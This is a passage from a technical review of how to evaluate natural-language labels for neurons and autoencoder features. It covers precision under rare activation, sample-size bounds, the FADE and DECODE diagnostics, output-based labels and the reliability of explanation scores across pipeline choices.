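Suppose a feature fires on 1 passage in 1,000. A scorer given the feature's label accepts 45 of 50 active passages and 2 of 50 random inactive ones. In this test, 45 of the 47 accepted passages are active, a precision of 96%. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the feature fires on 100. At the same rates, the scorer accepts 90 of those and 3,996 of the 99,900 inactive passages, so precision falls to 90 out of 4,086, or about 2%.

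| Measure | Test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages | 100,000 ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Active passages accepted | 45 | 90 |
| Inactive passages accepted | 2 | 3,996 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Correlation | 0.86 | 0.14 |

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of passages that activate the feature, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of inactive passages that the scorer accepts, then

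$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi$ at 0.001, false acceptances outnumber true ones even when $f$ is small. The 2% is a rough estimate, because 2 acceptances out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. That range puts precision between roughly 0.7% and 16%, still far below 96%.

The value of $\pi$ also depends on passage length. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will appear in at most about 0.3% of 32-token passages and 1.3% of 128-token passages, so reports of precision should include the passage length.

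AUROC stays at 0.93 in both columns because it doesn't depend on the proportion of active passages. This helps to explain a result in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which tested 18 metrics with two sanity checks. One check makes a correct concept too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, and the other makes it too broad. A reliable metric's score should fall in both cases. Only five metrics passed, including F1 and correlation. AUROC failed, and so did correlation computed on a mix of top and random excerpts. As the table suggests, a good metric isn't enough if the test contains far too many active passages.

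At 2% precision, an alarm that runs on ordinary text would be useless, since about 98 of every 100 alerts would be false. But someone choosing between two candidate labels for the same feature can still learn a lot from the balanced test.

### How many inactive passages are enough?

A scorer that accepts none of the 50 random inactive passages seems to settle the matter, but it doesn't. If the true rate of false acceptances is $f$, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent passages is $(1-f)^{50}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

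$$(1-f)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

A scorer can get a perfect result on 50 passages and still falsely accept nearly 6% of ordinary text. At that rate, it would accept about 5,800 of 100,000 inactive passages, and its precision would be 1.5%. For larger tests with no false acceptances, the upper bound on the false acceptance rate is close to $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of inactive passages tested.

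To find out how many passages a useful claim needs, start from the lowest acceptable precision $P$ and rearrange the earlier formula:

$$f \le \frac{r\pi(1-P)}{P(1-\pi)}, \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

The table gives the results for a feature that fires on 1 passage in 1,000, taking the recall as 90%.

| Precision to establish | Highest allowable rate of false acceptances | Random inactive passages needed, with none accepted |
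|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81% | 370 |
| 50% | 0.090% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 0.010% | 30,000 |

A single false acceptance raises the last figure to about 47,000. Detection uses roughly 170 input tokens per passage at Paulo and colleagues' rates, so testing one label on 30,000 passages takes about 5 million tokens. Nobody is likely to run this test on every feature in a large dictionary, but it may be practical for the few labels someone plans to rely on.

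The scorer's mistakes become a problem at this scale. If it wrongly accepts 1% of inactive passages, a perfect label would appear to have a precision of about 9%. Anyone running a test this large should check a sample of the accepted passages by hand or rescore them with a more reliable scorer.

Testing on similar inactive passages finds errors much faster, but doesn't by itself give an error rate for ordinary text. Suppose the scorer accepts 20 of 50 similar passages. If such passages make up 1 in 500 of ordinary text, they add about 80 false acceptances per 100,000 passages, and precision can't exceed about 53%. If they make up 1 in 20, they add about 2,000, and precision can't exceed about 4%. A report that uses similar inactive passages should therefore estimate how common they are. It still needs a random sample of the remaining passages, because a search for similar units finds only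 the kinds of confusion it was designed to find.

These bounds apply only to the text source that supplied the passages, so a bound computed from thirty thousand Wikipedia excerpts does not apply to false acceptances in computer code.

### Sampling the informative inputs more often

Evaluators can focus mostly on informative inputs and still get an estimate for ordinary ones. *Beyond Top Activations* does this for image classifiers, using people's judgments of whether each explanation fits to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept over a whole dataset. Labelling all 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600, and an affordable uniform sample might contain no examples of a rare concept.

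The method, a form of importance sampling, picks each image $x$ with a probability close to

$$q(x) \propto |\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|$$

Here $\bar a$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c$ is the presence of the concept, each measured as its difference from its average. The true $\bar c$ is unknown until people have judged the images, so a guess from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, is used instead. A fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over all images, in case the guess is wrong. The calculation then gives oversampled images less weight, so an image that was 30 times as likely to appear as under uniform sampling counts for a thirtieth as much. The usual tests that mix top and random excerpts don't include this correction.

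The raters were also unreliable, with an error rate of about 23%. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), had estimated 13% from a trial with five neurons that had clear concepts such as lizards. Either error rate is damaging for a rare concept, for the same reason as in the calculation above. The method therefore uses Bayes' rule instead of majority votes. If a concept is present in 5% of images and two of three raters see it in a given image, a majority vote counts it as present, but the probability that it is present is only about 15%. If all three raters see it, the probability rises to about 66%.

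Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a study by a factor of about 40. The main study covered five explanation methods and 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. It cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000.

The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one designed to fit the full range of activations. Two newer methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones, which the researchers attribute partly to the newer methods' focus on the strongest activations. The researchers used SigLIP to help both produce the Linear Explanations and interpret the raters' votes, which could have biased the results in that method's favour. When they interpreted the votes without SigLIP, Linear Explanations still came first, but its average correlations were only 0.10 to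 0.13.

These results concern neurons in image classifiers, and explanations of language model features might do better. Still, the calculation above makes a correlation of 0.2 over all inputs less surprising, since a label that looked excellent in a balanced test had a correlation of 0.14 in ordinary text. The correlation may also be low partly because no short description fits these neurons' whole range.

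### New texts that match the old ones

All of these tests use existing collections of text or images. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* adds a complementary test that uses newly generated text and needs no label for the feature. Given 15 excerpts that activate a feature, such as mentions of watermelons in recipes and shops, GPT-4.1-mini writes ten similar texts, such as a sentence about a watermelon-eating contest. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten texts that activate it.

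Leaving the label out of the prompt separates two kinds of error. When a feature doesn't activate on a text written from its label, either the label or the feature could be responsible. But if people can't tell a text apart from the feature's real examples and the feature still doesn't activate on it, the feature itself activates inconsistently, and any short label will overstate what it covers. In early trials, adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think the labels were sometimes too general.

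The main experiment started with 10,000 features from a million-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of those did well. Among the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The 82 are about 6% of the group, though the paper describes this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity. The estimate for any single feature is also rough because it rests on only ten texts. A feature that fires on 70% of matching texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time.

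The new texts seem sound. Annotators compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that were real examples.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One known cause of reduced sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature, such as "math", fails to activate because a more specific one, such as "algebra", activates instead. The label "math" would then need an exception that no set of activating examples could show.

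### Stating the coverage

Most of this information can fit in one sentence next to the explanation. For a label that was tested with the November 2026 design and had no false matches among the random passages, the sentence could read: "We tested this label on Wikipedia excerpts of up to 33 tokens: 50 that activate the feature, drawn from all four quartiles of its activation strength, and 50 random and 50 similar excerpts that do not activate it; we did not test it on code, conversation, other languages or longer passages, and our random sample is too small to rule out false matches on nearly 6% of ordinary Wikipedia text."

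## How can a report say where an explanation fails?

Coverage shows where someone tested a label. A reader also needs to know how the label fails there, because the fix depends on the type of failure. A label that is too broad needs a qualification. If a unit fires on three unrelated things and its label describes only one, it needs two more labels. Some units probably shouldn't have a label at all.

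The table applies five common failures to the "stop" feature. The last three rows invent some extra behaviour for it.

| Failure | Label | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | the word "stop" | Stays inactive on bus stops |
| Too narrow | "stop" after "don't" | Also fires on "won't stop" |
| One meaning of several | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Also fires on the names of chess openings |
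| Right about inputs, wrong about outputs | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Fires as described, but its effect is to make song titles more likely |
| No stable pattern | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Fires as described at its strongest, and otherwise on texts with nothing in common |

### Four scores and the patterns they form

A single score can't distinguish these failures, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) computes four. A language model, usually GPT-4o mini, writes test texts and rates existing ones.

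Clarity measures whether a label is precise enough to produce texts that activate the unit. The language model writes texts from the label, and the score compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts:

$$\text{clarity} = |2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1|$$

Clarity ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Suppose the model writes ten texts for the explanation "the word 'stop'", and two of them happen to contain "don't stop". The feature fires only on those two, so the other eight tie with the random texts at zero. The AUROC is then 0.6, which gives a clarity of 0.2.

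Responsiveness uses natural texts, some that activate the unit strongly and some that activate it less. The language model rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in each text. The metric then drops the partial cases and applies the same formula to test whether texts with the concept activate the unit more than texts without it.

Purity uses the same ratings to test whether the texts with the strongest activations all contain the concept. The researchers rank the texts by activation. For each text that contains the concept, they take the share of texts at or above its rank that contain it, then average these shares. For the label "stop after don't", the top three texts might contain "don't stop", "won't stop" and "don't stop", with no match further down. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so purity is 0.83.

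Faithfulness concerns the model's output. The target model continues random texts while the researchers multiply the unit's activation by various factors, and the language model judges how many continuations contain the concept. With $R_0$ as the share when the unit is switched off and $R_{\max}$ as the highest share that any factor achieves,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

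A rise from 10% of continuations to 37% gives a score of 0.30.

The pattern of the four scores suggests a cause. All rows of this table except the last come from Puri and colleagues' examples.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | Label close but not specific enough | "Belt", for a feature that fires on "under someone's belt" |
| Low responsiveness and purity | Label too broad | A label that covers many texts on which the feature stays weak |
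| Low purity only | Several meanings | A label that captures only the feature's main concept |
| Low clarity and purity | Unit reacts to too much | A feature that fires on "each" and on many unrelated words |
| Low faithfulness only | Label wrong about outputs, or the unit has little effect alone | |

"Belt" is also too broad, but its pattern differs from the second row's, probably because belts are rare in ordinary text and the natural sample contains few belts that leave the feature inactive. Random inactive texts hide broad labels in detection scoring for the same reason. Clarity reveals the problem because the language model writes new texts about belts.

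Low purity can mean that the label is too narrow or that the unit has several meanings. The scores look the same in both cases, because the unit fires strongly on texts outside the label, so someone has to read those texts to find the cause. If they contain "won't stop", the label needs widening, and if they contain chess openings, the unit needs a second label.

### What published labels score

Puri and colleagues scored labels for 1,000 random units in one layer of each model or autoencoder. The table gives the averages for Gemma-2-2B, first for features and then for neurons.

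| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 16,000-feature autoencoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia, 65,000-feature autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Puri and colleagues, neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

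Like "belt", feature labels often name roughly the right concept but aren't specific enough to trigger the feature. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of features with such labels, which had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Labels for the larger autoencoder were worse, perhaps because it divides concepts more finely. Neurons had clearer labels but lower purity, as one would expect if more of them have several meanings.

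The researchers' own labels beat Neuronpedia's on the first three measures, but the researchers had used FADE to tune their prompts, which gives their labels some advantage. Their comparison with Transluce's labels for Llama neurons is more informative. The top 10% of those labels by simulation score had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and their purity was worse, so choosing labels by simulation score did not filter out neurons with several meanings.

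The near-zero faithfulness for neurons is harder to interpret. Changing one neuron may have little effect regardless of its label, as in Huang and colleagues' intervention test, and the measure can't detect neurons that suppress a concept. A low score only means that nobody should use the label to predict how the neuron affects the output.

### Sorting failures by source

FADE leaves readers to diagnose failures from its scores. In *DECODE*, published in November 2026, experts instead sort features by the cause of failure, using a visual tool that guides them through three stages.

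1. The expert compares pairs of features with similar directions. If two features divide one concept arbitrarily, they go into the category "incoherent splitting". One expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which had its own feature. Labels can look right for both features, so this failure only shows when someone compares them.
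2. The expert reads 20 examples from across a feature's activation range, then labels from three explainers and their test scores. The verdict is "well-explained" or "need revision".
3. "Need revision" is a temporary category. If the explainers overlooked a shared word part or similar surface pattern, the feature becomes "missed syntax", and if they overlooked a topic or tone, "missed context". If the examples have no coherent pattern, it becomes "noisy activation", which puts the blame on the feature.

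Three experts each took about two hours to process 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. They classified 45% to 51% of the features as well-explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. All three therefore attributed most failures to the autoencoder, which would mean better prompts for the explainer can't fix them.

The software that extended the experts' judgements to the remaining features, over 99% of the total, performed poorly. The evaluation used 233 reference features that one of the researchers had categorized with help from a language model. The experts' hand-sorting had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 over the five categories, while the software's extensions had 0.23 to 0.29. The totals for missed syntax ranged from 70 features for one expert to 1,187 for another. Pooling the three experts' work gave an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.36 for rules based on test scores alone, mostly because pooling replaced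 the software's labels with an expert's judgement.

The judgements the experts made by hand still show the same pattern. Leaving out split features, 61 of their 81 final judgements of failure were "noisy activation". The tool had steered them towards ambiguous features, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole autoencoder.

A bigger problem for the conclusion is that DECODE has no category for features with several clear meanings. An expert may well call such a feature noisy because it has no single coherent pattern. The paper acknowledges that these features, and those best understood through their outputs, may need their own category. Some failures it attributes to the autoencoder could therefore be labelling failures.

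### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Most labels are based only on texts that activate the unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared these with labels based on how the unit changes the model's next words. One feature in the paper fires on text about business and competition, and amplifying it promotes words about war. It seems to handle phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that neither kind of evidence would reveal alone.

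Two methods provided the output evidence. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its internal state into scores for the next token, which shows which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The second amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which token scores change most. An explainer then turns the resulting list of tokens into a label. Neither method requires searching a large text collection.

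Each label then took two tests:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation.
- For the output test, the target model continued prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplified the labelled unit, and then did the same for two random units. The label passed if a judge model could match it to the right set of texts, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

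Input-based labels generally did better on the input test, and output-based labels did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 features, input-based labels passed the output test 49% of the time, while the two kinds of output-based label passed it 57% and 55% of the time. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence also raised the pass rate on the input test, from about 57% to 67%. Labels that combined all three sources beat labels from any one source on both tests, except that Transluce's labels for Llama neurons, which the lab had selected by simulation score, did slightly better on the input test.

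Combining input and output labels probably helps because they often contain different information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both labels for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 features and complementary for 23. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and the remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Longer labels may also help on the input test, which uses only the highest activation in each sentence, because they give the writer more chances to include a word that triggers the unit. The researchers suggest this to explain why one way of combining the evidence did better than another on that test.

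A label based on the inputs that activate a neuron can miss the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Transluce's label for when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

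Output evidence can also show that a feature that looks faulty works but was not activated by the reference texts. In some Gemma-2 autoencoders, up to 29% of the features never fired on these texts, so researchers call them dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features and built prompts from the tokens and labels produced by the output methods. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in its processing layers. When a feature never fires on the reference texts, "no activating text found" is therefore a safer description than "dead".

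### Writing the limits into the label

A report can list an explanation's failures next to its label, or change the label so that it covers several meanings or has an explicit boundary. It can also leave the label out when the evidence is too weak.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, write five descriptions per unit. They collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, group them into five clusters by similarity, and have a language model describe each cluster. They also score how similar the five descriptions are, since a unit with one meaning should get five near-copies. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning got separate descriptions for quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an". A search for one best label can miss some of a neuron's meanings. *LINE* (2026), which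 labels neurons in image models by repeatedly refining a guess, acknowledges that it may follow only one of them.

Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write texts for it and calculating how well the unit's activations separated those texts from control texts. The single labels in the table are GPT-4's labels from 2023 for GPT-2 XL, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined labels for the other models.

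| Units | Best of five, AUROC | Average of five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The paper emphasizes the best score among the five descriptions, which gives them an advantage over a single label because the best is chosen from five attempts. When the researchers assigned GPT-2 XL neurons random descriptions belonging to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, so the 0.85 is clearly above the baseline but by less than it seems. Comparing averages is fairer. On average, the descriptions are about as accurate as a single label for GPT-2 XL neurons and less accurate for Gemma Scope features. Five descriptions that are each as accurate as a single label are still more informative if they cover different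 meanings, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of a neuron's behaviour they cover together.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of vague label boundaries by replacing prose labels with a small formal language. Each term specifies an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category, and can be restricted to a context. In this language, the correct label for the "stop" feature is `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`, so a reader can see that the label excludes bus stops.

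These formal labels were about as accurate as prose on standard tests. They were also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two prose methods. The explainer was more consistent when writing them. Given different samples of the same feature's examples, it produced identical formal labels 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for prose. In one study, 24 AI experts read a label and wrote phrases that should activate the feature, plus a similar phrase that shouldn't. They did at least as well with formal labels as with prose on 9 of 12 features. One prose label misled a participant by adding that "expected to" indicates anticipation about future events, when the feature only fires on the phrase itself.

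A label can be precise and still have its boundary in the wrong place. The explainer saw only each feature's ten strongest examples, and the label `[:symbol stop:]` fails on 90% of the texts it matches. Some labels were also too terse. The category label "musician" wrongly suggested that "guitarist" would activate a feature that responds to names like Taylor Swift. The language produces long, incoherent lists for units with many meanings, and Boggust and colleagues say it doesn't solve polysemanticity.

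The third option is to give no explanation for a feature. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes WeightLens, a method that uses the model's weights to find tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature. It then runs each token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 33% of the features in Gemma-2-2B, 59% in GPT-2 small and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Labels written from activating texts also scored poorly on the features that WeightLens left out, so a missing description is a useful warning that other labels for the same feature may also be poor.

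A feature that the method refuses to describe may still have a meaning. The method accepts only tokens that activate a feature regardless of context, so it would decline to describe the "stop" feature, which has a simple and correct label but never fires on "stop" alone. A published refusal should therefore include the rule that led to it, such as "no single token activates this feature". The method also works only on transcoders, which are networks that use rarely active features to imitate one of the target model's processing layers.

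### Are the units or the labels at fault?

The standard view is that explanations fail because of the units being explained, at least when those units are neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes networks as often packing many unrelated concepts into a single neuron. It attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. If that is right, a single label for a neuron will often be wrong however good the explainer is, and only better units, such as autoencoder features, can help.

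*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that in the 2023 results, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, or 1.7%. The low figure could mean that most of the neurons are hard to explain, but a weak explainer would also produce a low figure.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the famous cases. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped start OpenAI's labelling project and find one of those cases, a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and his colleague Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron retrieves it, and that he knows of no other published circuit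 of this kind. The same model's last layer had seemed almost entirely illegible. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't have made the original layer illegible.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many extra functions are offshoots of the main one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Others only seemed to exist because of faulty tools. One tool looked only at earlier text, so a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often predicted the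 word "boat".

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, examined one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It grouped each neuron's activations by their role in the model's computation and found that most neurons have only one role, or one that far outweighs the others. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, which is the easiest test for an overly broad label to pass. The study concentrates on the strongest few percent of activations at each end of the range, where neurons have most of their influence, and acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

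Part of the disagreement is about how to count a neuron's meanings. The "John" neuron has two meanings when counted by the texts that activate it, but one when counted by what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated texts. But a label that seemed to cover only one of a neuron's several meanings may instead be wrong about what the neuron adds to the output.

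Two replies question how far Goodfire's results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and lists kinds that still need testing, including gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. This objection is serious because neurons in Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT experiment looked coherent within each text collection but not across collections.

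inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Individual neurons could be easy to label and the computation still hard to follow. The study didn't test Cammarata's 90% figure, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to do so.

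The evidence on autoencoder features gives Cammarata some support. DECODE's noisy units were features, not neurons, and in both FADE and PRISM, neurons responded more reliably than features to new texts written from their labels. FADE's purity scores are evidence against his view. Many failures once blamed on neurons probably came from explainers that were given only inputs, or only a few strong examples. The 90% figure is much less certain. It comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata writes that it depends on how far one goes into the weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A report that says whether a neuron is polysemantic therefore has to state both of those choices, and whether it grouped the activations by the texts that caused them or by their effect on the output.

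## How much of an explanation's score is noise?

Van der Ben and colleagues ran a labelling pipeline five times on one feature of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Three of the runs produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.73, 0.25 and −0.01. With only one run, they would not have seen this variation.

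The runs differed only in which texts the pipeline sampled. A score computed from a sample has a margin of error, but most label scores are published without one.

### Repeating the measurement

The study, from July 2026, measured how far scores move when someone changes a part of the pipeline that ideally wouldn't matter. It aimed for about 250 autoencoder features in each of two target models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a much larger Swiss multilingual model. Each label got four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and a version of FADE's purity. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

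- The corpus: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- The random draw: five separate draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly.
- The explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

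$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score over repeated runs. Suppose the standard deviation between features is 0.2. If the standard deviation of repeated scores for one feature is 0.1, the ICC is 0.04/0.05, or 0.80. If it is 0.4, the ICC is 0.04/0.20, or 0.20. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for the same feature differ more than chance would predict. The study treats an ICC of 0.75 or above as good and one below 0.50 as poor.

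Each cell of the table gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

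Simulation and detection are fairly reliable when the texts stay the same and only the label's wording changes. When the texts change, no score reaches 0.50 on either model. Fuzzing is unreliable throughout, even when the label's meaning stays the same, so it seems to depend partly on the label's wording.

Labels for the same feature were very similar in meaning across draws, as the algebra example suggests, but their scores varied a lot. Comparing labels therefore doesn't show whether a score is reliable.

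### Which features come out on top

Researchers often use scores to choose a few features to study or steer, so van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether the top of the ranking stays the same. If $A$ and $B$ are the $k$ highest-scoring features in two runs, their overlap is

$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten features that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap happens by chance, so the study divides the overlap $J_k$ by its value for random lists, which is roughly $k/(2N-k)$ for lists of $k$ features drawn from $N$. This ratio is called the lift, and a lift of 1 means the two runs agree no better than random picks.

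Across draws, the ten best features by simulation had a lift of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. Two random lists of ten from 240 features share 0.4 features on average, and the simulation lists did no better. Detection had a lift of 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus. Paraphrasing changed the lists far less. On Pythia, its lift for detection was 43, so about nine of the ten features stayed on the list.

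The top ten can be unstable even when the ICC is good. Detection had an ICC of 0.75 across the two explainers on Pythia, but the top-ten lift was only 2.56, or about one shared feature. The ICC covers the whole ranking, while the top ten depends on small differences among features with nearly equal scores.

Changing the corpus also changes which features can be tested. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired at least once on the Pile sample, only 215 fired on the Wikipedia sample, and 190 fired on all four samples. On Apertus, requiring ten activating texts cut the number of features from 264 to 130. An average score on Wikipedia therefore covers a somewhat different set of features from an average score on the Pile.

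Low reliability across corpora is harder to interpret than low reliability across draws, because a feature may really behave differently in code and in prose. But Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores disagreed even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Stable scores can also mislead, because they can support a different description on each corpus. One Apertus feature's label was about headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub, and all four labels had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw something similar in their experiment with BERT.

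### How general is this result?

The study describes average scores as stable across most conditions, but average simulation scores varied widely across draws. In the five draws, Pythia averaged 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, and Apertus averaged 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. The two models are unrelated, so their averages wouldn't rise and fall together like this if every feature had its own independent sample of texts. Something probably shifted all the scores in a draw at once, perhaps the positions the draw selected from the pool of 100.

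A shift like that lowers the ICC without changing any feature's rank. Based on the published averages and spreads, removing it would raise the ICC for simulation to only about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Most of the unreliability therefore comes from individual features' scores changing relative to each other.

The tests were also very small. The paper defines simulation as a correlation over tokens, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per text. A correlation over ten to twenty texts has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, about as large as the spread of scores within a draw. Simulation over thousands of tokens could be much more reliable.

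Detection used ten active and ten inactive texts with yes-or-no answers, so one answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features' scores was only 0.05 to 0.06 across draws, or about one answer. The algebra feature scored 0.65 in all five draws. Detection's ICC across draws is low partly because the test can't distinguish between features, even where each feature's score is steady.

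Averaging over more draws helps. A standard formula in test theory gives the reliability of the average of $m$ repeated scores:

$$\text{ICC}_m = \frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

For detection, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. The study's five draws for 239 Pythia features took about 6,000 language-model calls, so running that many draws would take a lot of calls for a whole dictionary but is feasible for a short list of features. It would probably be better to use the same calls for a larger test in each run.

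Van der Ben and colleagues note that they used one scorer, one layer per model and between 100 and 267 features per condition, and that their variance estimates are approximate. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may make wording seem to matter less than it does, although a smaller check with paraphrases from GPT-4o-mini gave similar results for simulation and detection. They don't claim that the findings hold for other scorers, layers or autoencoders. They tested only whether scores are consistent, and a perfectly consistent score could still measure the wrong thing.

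Their main finding is that pipeline choices account for more variation than the choice between three autoencoder designs. The designs accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of eight cases and 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus. A small difference between two papers' average scores is therefore weak evidence that one autoencoder is better, unless both papers used the same pipeline. The finding doesn't prove that all designs are equally interpretable.

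### An error bar on one label

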